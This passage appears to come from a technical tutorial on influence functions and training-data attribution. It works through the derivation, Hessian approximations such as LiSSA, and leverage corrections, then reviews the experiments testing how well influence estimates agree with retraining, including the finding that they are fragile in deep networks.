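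The word "counterfactual" also has a second use. In *Influential Instances*, Molnar describes leaving out a training example and retraining as "like a counterfactual question". Write $\hat\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training on the dataset $D$ produces, and $D\setminus z$ for the dataset without example $z$. The two questions then ask for different quantities:

$$f(x';\hat\theta(D))\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x;\hat\theta(D\setminus z))$$

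A counterfactual example changes the applicant and keeps the model fixed, while training-data attribution keeps the applicant fixed and changes the data the model was trained on. If the bank removed one past borrower who had defaulted and retrained the model, the constant in its formula might move from −3 to −2.8. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 40 would then have a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.27. The difference of 0.04 is the past borrower's effect on the prediction. A search over incomes and debts cannot find this effect because it uses only the original model.

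Answering the second question exactly would take a retraining for every past borrower, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions instead.

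## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing one training example

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining the model. DFBETA and Cook's distance measure the exact change that the influence function approximates.

### Deletion diagnostics

DFBETA subtracts the parameters fitted without an example from those fitted with it, so the 70-year-old's −4 and +0.1 mean that the line without this patient is $-1+0.1\times\text{age}$. The two numbers are hard to compare, since one is in days and the other in days per year of age. Cook's distance uses predictions instead:

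$$D_i=\frac{\sum_{j}\bigl(\hat y_j-\hat y_j^{(-i)}\bigr)^2}{p\cdot\text{MSE}}$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the prediction for example $j$, $\hat y_j^{(-i)}$ is the prediction after refitting without example $i$, $p$ is the number of parameters and MSE is the model's mean squared error. Removing the 70-year-old changes the predictions for the five patients by +1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 days, and the squares of these changes sum to 15. Statisticians usually compute the MSE here by dividing the total loss by the number of examples minus the number of parameters, which gives $10/(5-2)=10/3$. Cook's distance is then $15/(2\times 10/3)=2.25$. It is 0.56 for the 30-year-old, who is one day off the line, while the 70-year-old is two days off.

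In *Influential Instances*, Molnar notes that the MSE makes little sense for a classifier, so for his penguins he dropped the denominator and averaged the absolute changes in the predicted probability of "female". This measure gave the 1.2 percentage points for the most influential bird. Such an average can hide a much larger effect on one prediction, so Molnar also measured the changes in the prediction for a single penguin. The training birds that influenced that prediction most were heavy and had deep bills.

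### Deriving the formula

An influence function uses the effect of a very small change in a training example's weight to estimate the effect of removing it. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much an estimate depends on individual data points. Statisticians worked out the main result by 1982, but mostly applied it to small problems, such as one from 1980 with 24 examples and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning.

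Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original model. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the extra term cancels the loss on $z$ in the average, which removes $z$ from the objective. The remaining losses are still divided by $n$ rather than $n-1$, but this doesn't change where the minimum is.

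At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

If $\varepsilon$ changes a little, the parameters have to move so that the left side stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives the rate at which they move. The first term changes only because the parameters do, and its rate of change is the average matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second term contributes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ and a further part that is multiplied by $\varepsilon$ and so vanishes at $\varepsilon=0$. This leaves

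$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function for the parameters. To estimate the effect of removal, multiply it by $-1/n$, as if the rate at $\varepsilon=0$ held all the way to $\varepsilon=-1/n$:

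$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Molnar describes this step as lowering the loss of $z$. That is true of adding weight to $z$, but removing $z$ moves the parameters the opposite way and normally raises its loss.

The last step applies the chain rule to a query $q$. Its loss changes by its gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

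With the gradient of the query's prediction on the left instead of the gradient of its loss, the formula estimates the change in the prediction. Koh and Liang's score omits the factor $-1/n$, so it has the opposite sign. Below, a score is the predicted change after removing the training example.

### The Hessian and the 70-year-old

The Hessian describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum, which depends on the direction. For the five patients it is

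$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&100\\100&5400\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising $\theta_0$ by 1 adds a day to every prediction and raises the average loss by 1. If $\theta_1$ also falls by 0.02, the combined change only tilts the line around the average age of 50, and the average loss rises by 0.08. The loss is therefore steep in the direction that shifts the line up or down and much flatter in the direction that tilts it. Multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this difference by making the parameter change larger in flat directions and smaller in steep ones.

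The 70-year-old stayed two days longer than predicted, which gives a gradient of $(-4,-280)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives $(8,-0.2)$, and dividing by the five patients gives $(1.6,-0.04)$. The estimated line without this patient is therefore $-3.4+0.16\times\text{age}$, which predicts 9.4 days for the 80-year-old, down 1.6 from 11. Actually retraining without the patient lowers the prediction by 4 days.

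### A mean of four numbers

A one-parameter model shows where such errors come from. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for $x$ is $\theta-x$, which at $\theta=4$ is −6 for the number 10. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so $H=1$.

According to the formula, removing 10 changes the mean by $\tfrac14\times 1\times(-6)=-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

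For a query at 1, the gradient is $4-1=3$, and the predicted change in its loss is $3\times(-1.5)=-4.5$. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. For a query at 3, the gradient is 1 and the predicted change is −1.5, but the true change is 0 because the estimate moves from one unit above 3 to one unit below it.

| Query | Change by the formula | Change if the loss is recomputed at 2.5 | True change |
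|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.50 | −3.38 | −4.00 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −0.38 | 0 |

The table shows two separate errors. One is in the parameter, which the formula moves by 1.5 when it should move by 2. The formula uses the curvature of all four losses, including the loss on the removed example, 10. Four losses have more total curvature than three, so the predicted move is too small.

The other error is in the query's loss. The formula extends the slope at 4 as a straight line, but the loss is a parabola that flattens and then rises beyond the query. For the query at 1, the two errors partly cancel, and the formula happens to come closer than the recomputed loss. For the query at 3, the straight line keeps falling after the true loss has begun to rise.

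Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. If it contains a hundred copies of each of the four numbers, the mean is still 4, and removing a single 10 changes it by −0.01504, while the formula predicts −0.0150. For the query at 3, the predicted change in loss is −0.0150 and the true change is −0.0149. With 400 numbers, removing one hardly changes the total curvature, and the estimate moves so little that the parabola is nearly straight over that distance.

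If we remove all one hundred 10s, the estimates add up to $100\times(-0.015)=-1.5$, but the mean again falls by 2. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of attribution methods, reports that in experiments on groups of related training examples, the summed scores also tended to underestimate a group's effect, but they ranked the groups well.

The formula can also estimate the effect of changing an example. Koh and Liang subtract the old example's gradient from the new one's and apply the same inverse Hessian. If the 10 was a typing error for 3, the gradient changes from −6 to 1, and the predicted change in the mean is $-\tfrac14\times 7=-1.75$. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 3 is 2.25, which is exactly 1.75 below the original mean of 4. The parameter estimate is exact because the replacement has the same curvature as the original. In linear regression,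 the estimate is also exact for a corrected outcome, because the curvature depends only on the features.

### Correcting for leverage

In linear regression, a single number per example determines how far the estimate falls short. The leverage $h$ of an example is the rate at which the model's prediction for it changes when its outcome changes. For the hospital's line it is

$$h=\frac1n+\frac{(\text{age}-\text{mean age})^2}{\sum_j(\text{age}_j-\text{mean age})^2}$$

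The 70-year-old has a leverage of $h=0.2+400/1000=0.6$, so the influence function gives only $1-h$, or 40%, of the true change in the parameters. Dividing −1.6 days by 0.4 gives −4, the result of retraining. Dividing by $1-h$ also corrects every other row of the five-patient table. For the mean of four numbers, where each leverage is 1/4, it changes −1.5 to −2.

In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so their average over $n$ examples is $p/n$. The error therefore stays small when there are many examples per parameter, not just many examples. The line has two parameters for five patients, and its leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

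In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested the corrected scores on logistic regression, the type of model in the bank example. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the examples from five datasets of images, emails and sound clips, and compared the predicted effects with the actual effects of refitting the model. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected ones were close to the actual effect in nearly every case. On a sixth dataset, of film reviews, the two methods agreed when there were far more reviews than parameters and diverged as the number of reviews was reduced.

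The correction amounts to a Newton step, which fits a parabola to the loss on the remaining examples at the current parameters and jumps to its lowest point. The plain influence function still includes the curvature of the removed example. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the statistician Pregibon found this step remarkably accurate for logistic regression in 1981. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that the step lands close to the retrained model if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), curves strongly enough near the step and has a Hessian that changes only slowly along it. Convexity is essential because, if the loss has several low points, the step may land near one that retraining would not reach.

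### Influence as similarity

Molnar suggests reading the formula as a measure of similarity between the training example and the query, as the model has learned it. Without the inverse Hessian, it would be the dot product of their gradients. The result is large and positive if both examples would pull the parameters in the same direction. Removing the training example then raises the query's loss, and Hammoudeh and Lowd call such an example a proponent. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the score is negative and the example is an opponent. With the four numbers, 10 pulls the estimate up and a query at 1 pulls it down, so 10 is an opponent of that query.

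This similarity can differ greatly from resemblance between inputs. Koh and Liang compared the two using a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The influence score depends on the model's error on the training image, its error on the query, and how similar the two images are after correction by the inverse Hessian. A training image that the model classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no influence, however much it looks like the query.

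When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a positive similarity and only the labels determine the sign of the influence. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were also 7s. A user who looked only for similar images with the same label would have counted these 7s as support for the prediction.

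### Avoiding the Hessian

The formula is easy to compute for two parameters, but the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries. With a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, and inverting it would take far more computation than writing out those entries.

Koh and Liang's solution begins with the order of the calculation. For a query $q$ they first compute

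$$s=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$$

which is a list with one number per parameter. The score of any training example is then its gradient multiplied entry by entry with $s$, added up and divided by $n$. One difficult calculation per query therefore serves the entire training set.

The difficult calculation requires only the product of the Hessian with a list of numbers $v$, not the full Hessian. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and a method from 1994 finds it with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient requires.

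Conjugate gradient, the first of the two solvers in the paper, turns the inversion into a search for the list $t$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$$

The gradient of this expression is $Ht-v$, so at the minimum $Ht=v$ and $t=H^{-1}v$. The method needs one product with $H$ per step and reaches the exact answer in at most as many steps as there are parameters, though a good approximation usually takes far fewer. However, every step requires a pass through the whole training set.

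LiSSA, the second solver, samples the data instead. It relies on the series

$$H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. To find $H^{-1}v$, start with $r_0=v$ and repeat

$$r_j=v+(I-H)\,r_{j-1}$$

With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the answer is 2, and successive rounds give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. With a curvature of 2.5, they give 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63 and swing ever wider, so the user first has to scale the loss down. A very small curvature makes convergence slow. At 0.01, it takes about 460 rounds to come within 1% of the answer.

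LiSSA saves computation by replacing $H$ in each round with the second derivatives of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. Each round is then noisy but correct on average, so LiSSA repeats the whole run several times and averages the results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Koh and Liang adapted an existing algorithm. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that LiSSA's updates are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, applied to the expression that conjugate gradient minimises.

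LiSSA therefore has settings that can be chosen badly, as training does. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) found that it may never converge if it samples too few examples per round, which earlier work had not addressed. LiSSA is also slow for large models, often needing thousands of rounds according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Later work on language models turned to EK-FAC, which splits the curvature matrix into small factors that are easy to invert.

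Hammoudeh and Lowd cite reports of a single query taking several hours. They add that retraining may be faster when there are many queries, because the retrained models can be stored and reused, whereas $s$ must be recomputed for each query.

### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang checked the estimates against leave-one-out retraining on MNIST. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that image's loss, removing one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, both with conjugate gradient and with LiSSA using ten runs of 5,000 rounds. Those runs sampled 50,000 images in total, fewer than the training set contains. A single LiSSA run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

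*Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation*, an online walkthrough, repeats this experiment with more ways of handling the Hessian. Estimates from exact inversion and conjugate gradient agreed almost perfectly with retraining. Estimates from LiSSA followed the same trend with more scatter, as did those from a substitute matrix built from the training examples' gradients. Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian, which ignores how pairs of parameters interact, gave much worse estimates. Simplifying the Hessian to save computation can therefore make the estimates much less accurate, even for a simple model.

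Logistic regression satisfies the derivation's assumptions. Its loss is smooth and convex, and the small penalty that Koh and Liang put on large parameters gives it exactly one minimum, which training can reach. Neural networks generally violate these assumptions, so the more interesting test was on a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images.

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a very small neural network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. After 500,000 steps the network still had not reached a minimum, and they had to add a small constant to the diagonal of its Hessian, a fix known as damping, before they could use it in the formula. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

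That correlation is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The 100 images were chosen using the estimates, so the test could not reveal an image with a large actual effect but a small estimated one. Pearson correlation also doesn't show whether the estimated effects were the right size.

Koh and Liang retrained the network by continuing from the trained parameters for another 30,000 steps without the image in question, rather than starting again from random values. The starting point makes no difference for logistic regression, whose loss has only one minimum, but it does for a neural network. Continuing from the trained parameters keeps the new model near the old one, where a local estimate is most likely to be right. The experiment is therefore evidence about a small adjustment to an existing network, and does not show what the network would have become if the image had never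 been in its training set.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for using the formula before training has reached a minimum. A Newton step from such a point combines a continuation of the unfinished training, which is roughly the same whichever example is removed, with the influence of the removed example. The formula can therefore still be used to compare examples if the parameters are close to a minimum.

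### Dogs, fish and four children

In one application of influence scores, Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was Inception v3, a large image network, with only its top layer retrained for the task. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, with a kernel that compares raw pixels. Both correctly labelled the same test photograph of a fish.

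For the SVM, influence fell with pixel distance from the test image, and distant training photographs had almost none. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful, much as in a nearest-neighbour classifier. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Both fish and dogs could help or harm, and some of the most helpful photographs were of dogs.

The pattern of scores distinguished the two models, which accuracy on the test photograph could not have done. Koh and Liang also conclude from the two most helpful photographs for each model that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish. This evidence is weaker because it depends on a person guessing what two pictures have in common.

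Koh and Liang also applied influence functions to a problem with a known answer. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data.

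Inspecting the parameters did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on the prediction for that child. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The one who had not returned to hospital helped the prediction, and the other three harmed it.

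This is better evidence than the photographs, because the experimenters had planted the fault themselves and the method found it. It was also an easy case, because the model was a logistic regression with more than a hundred examples per parameter, and the fault lay in four unusual records that nothing else in the data could offset.

### Finding mislabelled data

A team that suspects errors in its training data can't check every record, so it must choose which to check. Koh and Liang ranked records by self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on a record would change if that record were removed from the training data. A high value means the model fits the record only because it trained on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that some researchers define memorisation this way.

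They tested the ranking on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam. They reversed the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person who inspects emails in ranked order and corrects every wrong label. Over 40 repetitions, inspecting emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than inspecting those with the highest loss first or choosing at random. The method needed no separate set of correctly labelled emails.

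Self-influence's advantage over ranking by highest loss probably comes from the Hessian. In logistic regression, self-influence is the squared error times a measure of how unusual the example is, so among emails with equally bad predictions, it is higher for those that few other emails resemble. The experiment makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice, since real labelling errors are rarely random and a real inspector would miss some.

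As a measurement, self-influence can be far off even when its ranking is useful. The 70-year-old's loss is 4, and removing the patient raises it to 25, because the refitted line predicts 6 days for a stay of 11. The increase is therefore 21, while the influence function predicts 4.8. For linear regression no retraining is necessary to see this. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), which studies whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data, gives the exact increase in terms of the example's error $e$ and its leverage:

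$$\frac{e^2\,(2h-h^2)}{(1-h)^2}$$

With an error of 2 and a leverage of 0.6, this is 21. The shortfall is largest for records with high leverage, which are often the ones a person checking the data most wants to find.

Koh and Liang also used the formula for data poisoning, which means tampering with training examples to make a model fail on chosen inputs.

### Limits

Molnar lists three limits of influence functions. The first is that the loss must be twice differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, so the method does not apply to random forests such as the penguin model.

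Even a model with parameters can fail the condition. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 minimises the sum of absolute differences, a loss made of straight lines. The second derivative of this loss is zero wherever it exists, so the Hessian cannot be inverted, even though removing the 10 moves the median from 2.5 to 2.

The loss of an SVM has a similar kink. It is zero for examples that the model classifies with enough confidence and rises in a straight line for the rest. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to it directly, the estimates were considerably too large. The slope of the line is the same however close an example is to the kink, so the formula cannot account for the point at which the example would stop affecting the parameters.

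They avoided this problem by keeping the trained model and smoothing the loss only when computing influence. The estimates' Pearson correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.95 for a close approximation to the original loss and 0.91 for a smoother one. However, the amount of smoothing has to be chosen, and too much made the estimates worse.

The second limit is that the estimate is local. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained parameters and assumes that they still apply at the parameters retraining would reach. Molnar warns that the true influence may be higher or lower, and that the close agreement with retraining in Koh and Liang's examples may not hold for others. The derivation supports only claims about very small changes in an example's weight, so predicting the effect of removing the example requires evidence that the estimates agree with retraining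 for that kind of model. For linear models, the leverage indicates in advance which estimates to distrust, but neural networks have no equally simple exact check.

The third limit is that influence scores have no conventional threshold for separating influential examples from the rest. Sorting the training set always produces a top ten, even if only the first three examples matter. Statisticians have rules of thumb for Cook's distance, though they disagree about the right value. A common cut-off of 1 would single out only the 70-year-old among the five patients. In the hospital data, the gap between the four children and everyone else was so wide that no threshold was needed.

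## The 2021 test of influence estimates in deep networks

Koh and Liang reported that their influence estimates agreed well with the results of retraining for one small neural network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the same test on networks with a few dozen to 25.5 million parameters in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in May 2021. They concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones.

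### The protocol

The test follows Koh and Liang's procedure. For a query, often the test example with the highest loss, Basu and colleagues remove the training examples with the highest influence scores one at a time. After each removal they continue training for 5% to 13% of the original number of steps, then correlate the actual changes in the query's loss with the estimated ones. They report both Pearson and Spearman correlations but prefer Spearman, because most users want the examples in the right order of importance.

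Basu and colleagues compared this continued training with training from scratch and found that the final parameters differed little and the correlations were similar.

### Iris: networks with an exact Hessian

The smallest networks classified irises by species, using four measurements from each of 150 flowers of three species. These networks have so few parameters that Basu and colleagues could compute and invert the Hessian exactly. Any disagreement between the influence estimates and retraining therefore came from the influence formula or the way they retrained, not from an approximation such as LiSSA.

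Influence estimates for a network with one hidden layer of five units reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when Basu and colleagues trained it with weight decay, and 0.51 without. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which keeps the parameters small and raises the curvature by $2\lambda$ in every direction. Without it, the loss was completely flat in some directions, so the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping of 0.001. Even with damping, the inverse Hessian turns a gradient of 1 into an estimated parameter change of 1,000 where the curvature is 0.001. A weight decay of 0.005 would add 0.01 to the curvature and reduce the estimate to about 91. Retraining for a few thousand steps is unlikely to move the parameters by close to 1,000, and the estimated parameter changes were much further from the actual ones in the network without weight decay.

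The correlation also fell as the hidden layer grew, from 0.82 with 8 units to 0.56 with 50. By a simple count, the narrower network has 67 parameters and the wider one has 403, which is more than the number of flowers. In linear regression, the formula's error depends on the number of parameters per example. Neural networks have no such exact rule, but the drop is consistent with the linear case.

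The correlation also fell as the network became deeper, and was considerably lower at eight layers. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to the curvature in the steepest direction, which rose with depth. This evidence is indirect, because the formula works well on a steep parabola. The formula becomes inaccurate when the curvature changes between the old parameters and the new ones, and high curvature at the trained parameters doesn't measure that change.

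Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA's sampled estimate lowered the correlations only slightly, though the loss of accuracy was greater in deeper networks. Nobody can compute the exact version for large networks, so the size of the error there is unknown.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10: from thousands to millions of parameters

Basu and colleagues next repeated Koh and Liang's experiment with the small convolutional network. For the 100 most influential images, the estimates again agreed well with retraining, provided the network had weight decay. They then removed 100 images from the 30th percentile of the influence scores, which the original test had not done, and the correlations dropped sharply. Some drop is expected, because these images have similar scores and a small error can reorder them. But the result means that the earlier success applies only to the most influential images.

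Spearman correlations also varied with the query, from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They began to fall once the weight decay $\lambda$ exceeded 0.01.

For larger networks, the 2021 test used the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the Spearman correlation over the 40 most influential training images. The "hard" query is the test image with the highest loss, and the "median" query has a loss in the middle of the range. LeNet, an early convolutional network, has 44,000 parameters. The number in each of the other networks' names is its number of layers.

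| Network | MNIST, hard query | MNIST, median query | MNIST, hard query, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hard query | CIFAR-10, median query | CIFAR-10, hard query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
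| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With 40 pairs of values, a correlation below about 0.31 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The test therefore detected no relation between the estimates and the results of retraining for the hard query in the three largest networks on MNIST, even with weight decay.

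The estimates did worse on the median query than on the hard one in nine of the eleven comparisons. Basu and colleagues call the drop on CIFAR-10 marginal, although LeNet's Pearson correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.45. A likely reason is that the formula multiplies by the gradient of the query's loss, which is close to zero if the network already classifies the query with near certainty. Every training image then has a tiny effect that is hard to measure.

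Weight decay affected the estimates less consistently than on Iris. Without it, LeNet's estimates on CIFAR-10 were almost useless, but those for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 were better. These reversals may be due to chance, since a correlation of 0.42 from 40 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.12 to 0.65. Basu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001 for every network and suggest that each may need a different amount.

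The 2021 paper attributes the better results on CIFAR-10 to networks being less over-parameterised there than on MNIST. This makes sense only if it means that CIFAR-10 is the harder task and so leaves a network with less spare capacity. The two training sets are of similar size, so the difference can't be in the number of parameters per image.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the estimates for ResNet18 were much worse. Their Spearman correlation averaged 0.11 over eight queries spread across the range of losses, compared with 0.78 in a similar test of the small network on a tenth of MNIST.

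The largest test used a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters, trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Basu and colleagues picked two test photographs at random, of a kit fox and a gila monster, and removed each of the 50 most influential training photographs in turn. Every correlation was below 0.15.

As a control, they then continued training for the same two passes over the data without removing anything. The result raises doubts about the test as much as about the estimates. Accuracy hardly changed, but the loss fell by 0.679 on one of the two photographs and rose by 0.066 on the other. The fall must have been for the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss was only 0.081 to begin with. By comparison, a single training photograph accounts for less than a millionth of the average loss that training minimises.

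Chance differences between runs would lower the correlation, while a shift common to every continued run would not, and a single control run can't distinguish the two. Basu and colleagues saw large variation among the measured effects and question whether leave-one-out retraining can give reliable answers at this scale.

The lists of influential photographs still looked partly reasonable. The list for the kit fox included red wolves, dingoes and basenjis, but also an iguana and an African elephant. A reader shown only the wolves and dingoes would probably accept them as an explanation, even though the influence estimates had almost no agreement with the results of retraining.

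### Did the test cause the failure?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure may have caused the apparent failure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and tested the differences statistically, which Basu and colleagues had not done. They compared networks with and without weight decay, networks whose parameters were averaged over the last part of training, and Bayesian networks, which learn a range of values for each parameter. Neither depth nor width significantly affected the Spearman correlation. Regularised networks gave better estimates, and Bayesian networks gave the best in almost all cases, although the paper also reports no significant difference between the types of model.

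This is useful evidence that training only one network per setting can produce a spurious trend. But the refutation is weaker than it seems, because the experiments differ. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is in effect a logistic regression on their features, and its loss is convex, so depth is unlikely to violate the assumptions behind the formula. Basu and colleagues describe no such restriction. The two teams also removed different flowers, since Epifano and colleagues chose the 40 with the highest loss instead of the most influential ones.

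Epifano and colleagues found much the same failure in larger networks. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. The correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST.

They blame the measurement for this, starting with Spearman correlation. In one comparison, a small Iris network and a 128-unit MNIST network both scored about 0.85, although the estimates were close to the true changes for the Iris network and far off for the MNIST network. This is a fair warning that bad estimates can get a high Spearman correlation, but it doesn't help the case for influence functions, because the dispute is about low scores.

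Their objection to continued training is stronger. They tracked the query's loss during retraining, and it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They take the jumps as a sign that the network had left the minimum where it started. If so, the measured change includes the effect of moving to another part of the loss surface, which the formula doesn't estimate. Basu and colleagues' comparison with training from scratch doesn't resolve this objection, because both procedures could be noisy and still give similar correlations.

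The third objection, suggested by Epifano and colleagues, is that the formula may be too coarse to predict the small effect of removing one example from a large dataset. Removing an example changes its weight by $1/n$, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. But for a model of fixed size, the formula's error shrinks as $n$ grows, as it did when a hundred copies of each number replaced the original four. The actual effect does become harder to measure.

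### Small effects and noisy retraining

The problem can be put in numbers. Suppose the true effects of different examples have a spread of $s$, each retraining adds independent random noise with a spread of $\sigma$, and the experimenter averages $m$ retrainings per example. If $r$ is the correlation between the estimates and the true effects, the experimenter will on average observe roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/m}}$$

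If the noise is ten times the spread of the effects, even perfect estimates will show a correlation of only 0.10 with one retraining per example. Raising this to 0.90 takes about 430 retrainings per example. A low correlation from single retrainings, as on ImageNet, can therefore occur whether the estimates are good or bad.

Later experiments support this reading. In a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that estimated leave-one-out effects had almost no correlation with those measured from individual training runs, but agreed well with measurements averaged over very many runs. The estimates came from a method that differentiates through the steps of training, so this agreement isn't evidence for the influence formula. Such a test takes a lot of computation even when the dataset is small. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT2-small, a small language model, on 1,024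 text sequences and needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 removals.

Removing a single training example usually has little effect on a model's predictions. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) found that a small fraction of the examples accounted for most of the large effects. Removing groups of examples has larger effects, and Basu and colleagues recommend it for large networks. In their preliminary trial with ResNet18 on MNIST, however, the correlations between estimated and actual effects were only 0.01 to 0.21 for groups of various sizes.

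Noise cannot explain all of the mismatch between influence estimates and the results of continued training. On Iris, Basu and colleagues used the entire training set at every step and restarted from the same parameters each time, so there was no chance variation between removals. The correlation of 0.51 without weight decay therefore reflects a real gap between the formula's estimates and the effects of continued training on that network. Epifano and colleagues' repetitions are evidence about whether such gaps grow with depth and width, but not about whether they exist.

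Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the validation is flawed, there is no evidence that influence explanations are inaccurate, but the Iris result is some evidence of inaccuracy. More importantly, a flawed validation also provides no evidence that the explanations are accurate for a ResNet50, and anyone relying on them needs such evidence. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) says, more cautiously, that some of the reported failures can depend on the evaluation protocol.

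*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) also argues that leave-one-out retraining is the wrong standard even without noise. It considers a test example that is an exact copy of a training example, and holds that if the model classifies it correctly, the training copy should count as its most influential example. But removing the copy changes almost nothing if the surrounding data already determine the answer. The disagreement is about whether "influential" refers to where the model could have learned the answer, in which case the copy may be the better choice, or to what would happen without the copy, in which case the small effect measured by retraining is the right result.

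### Imperceptible changes to the query

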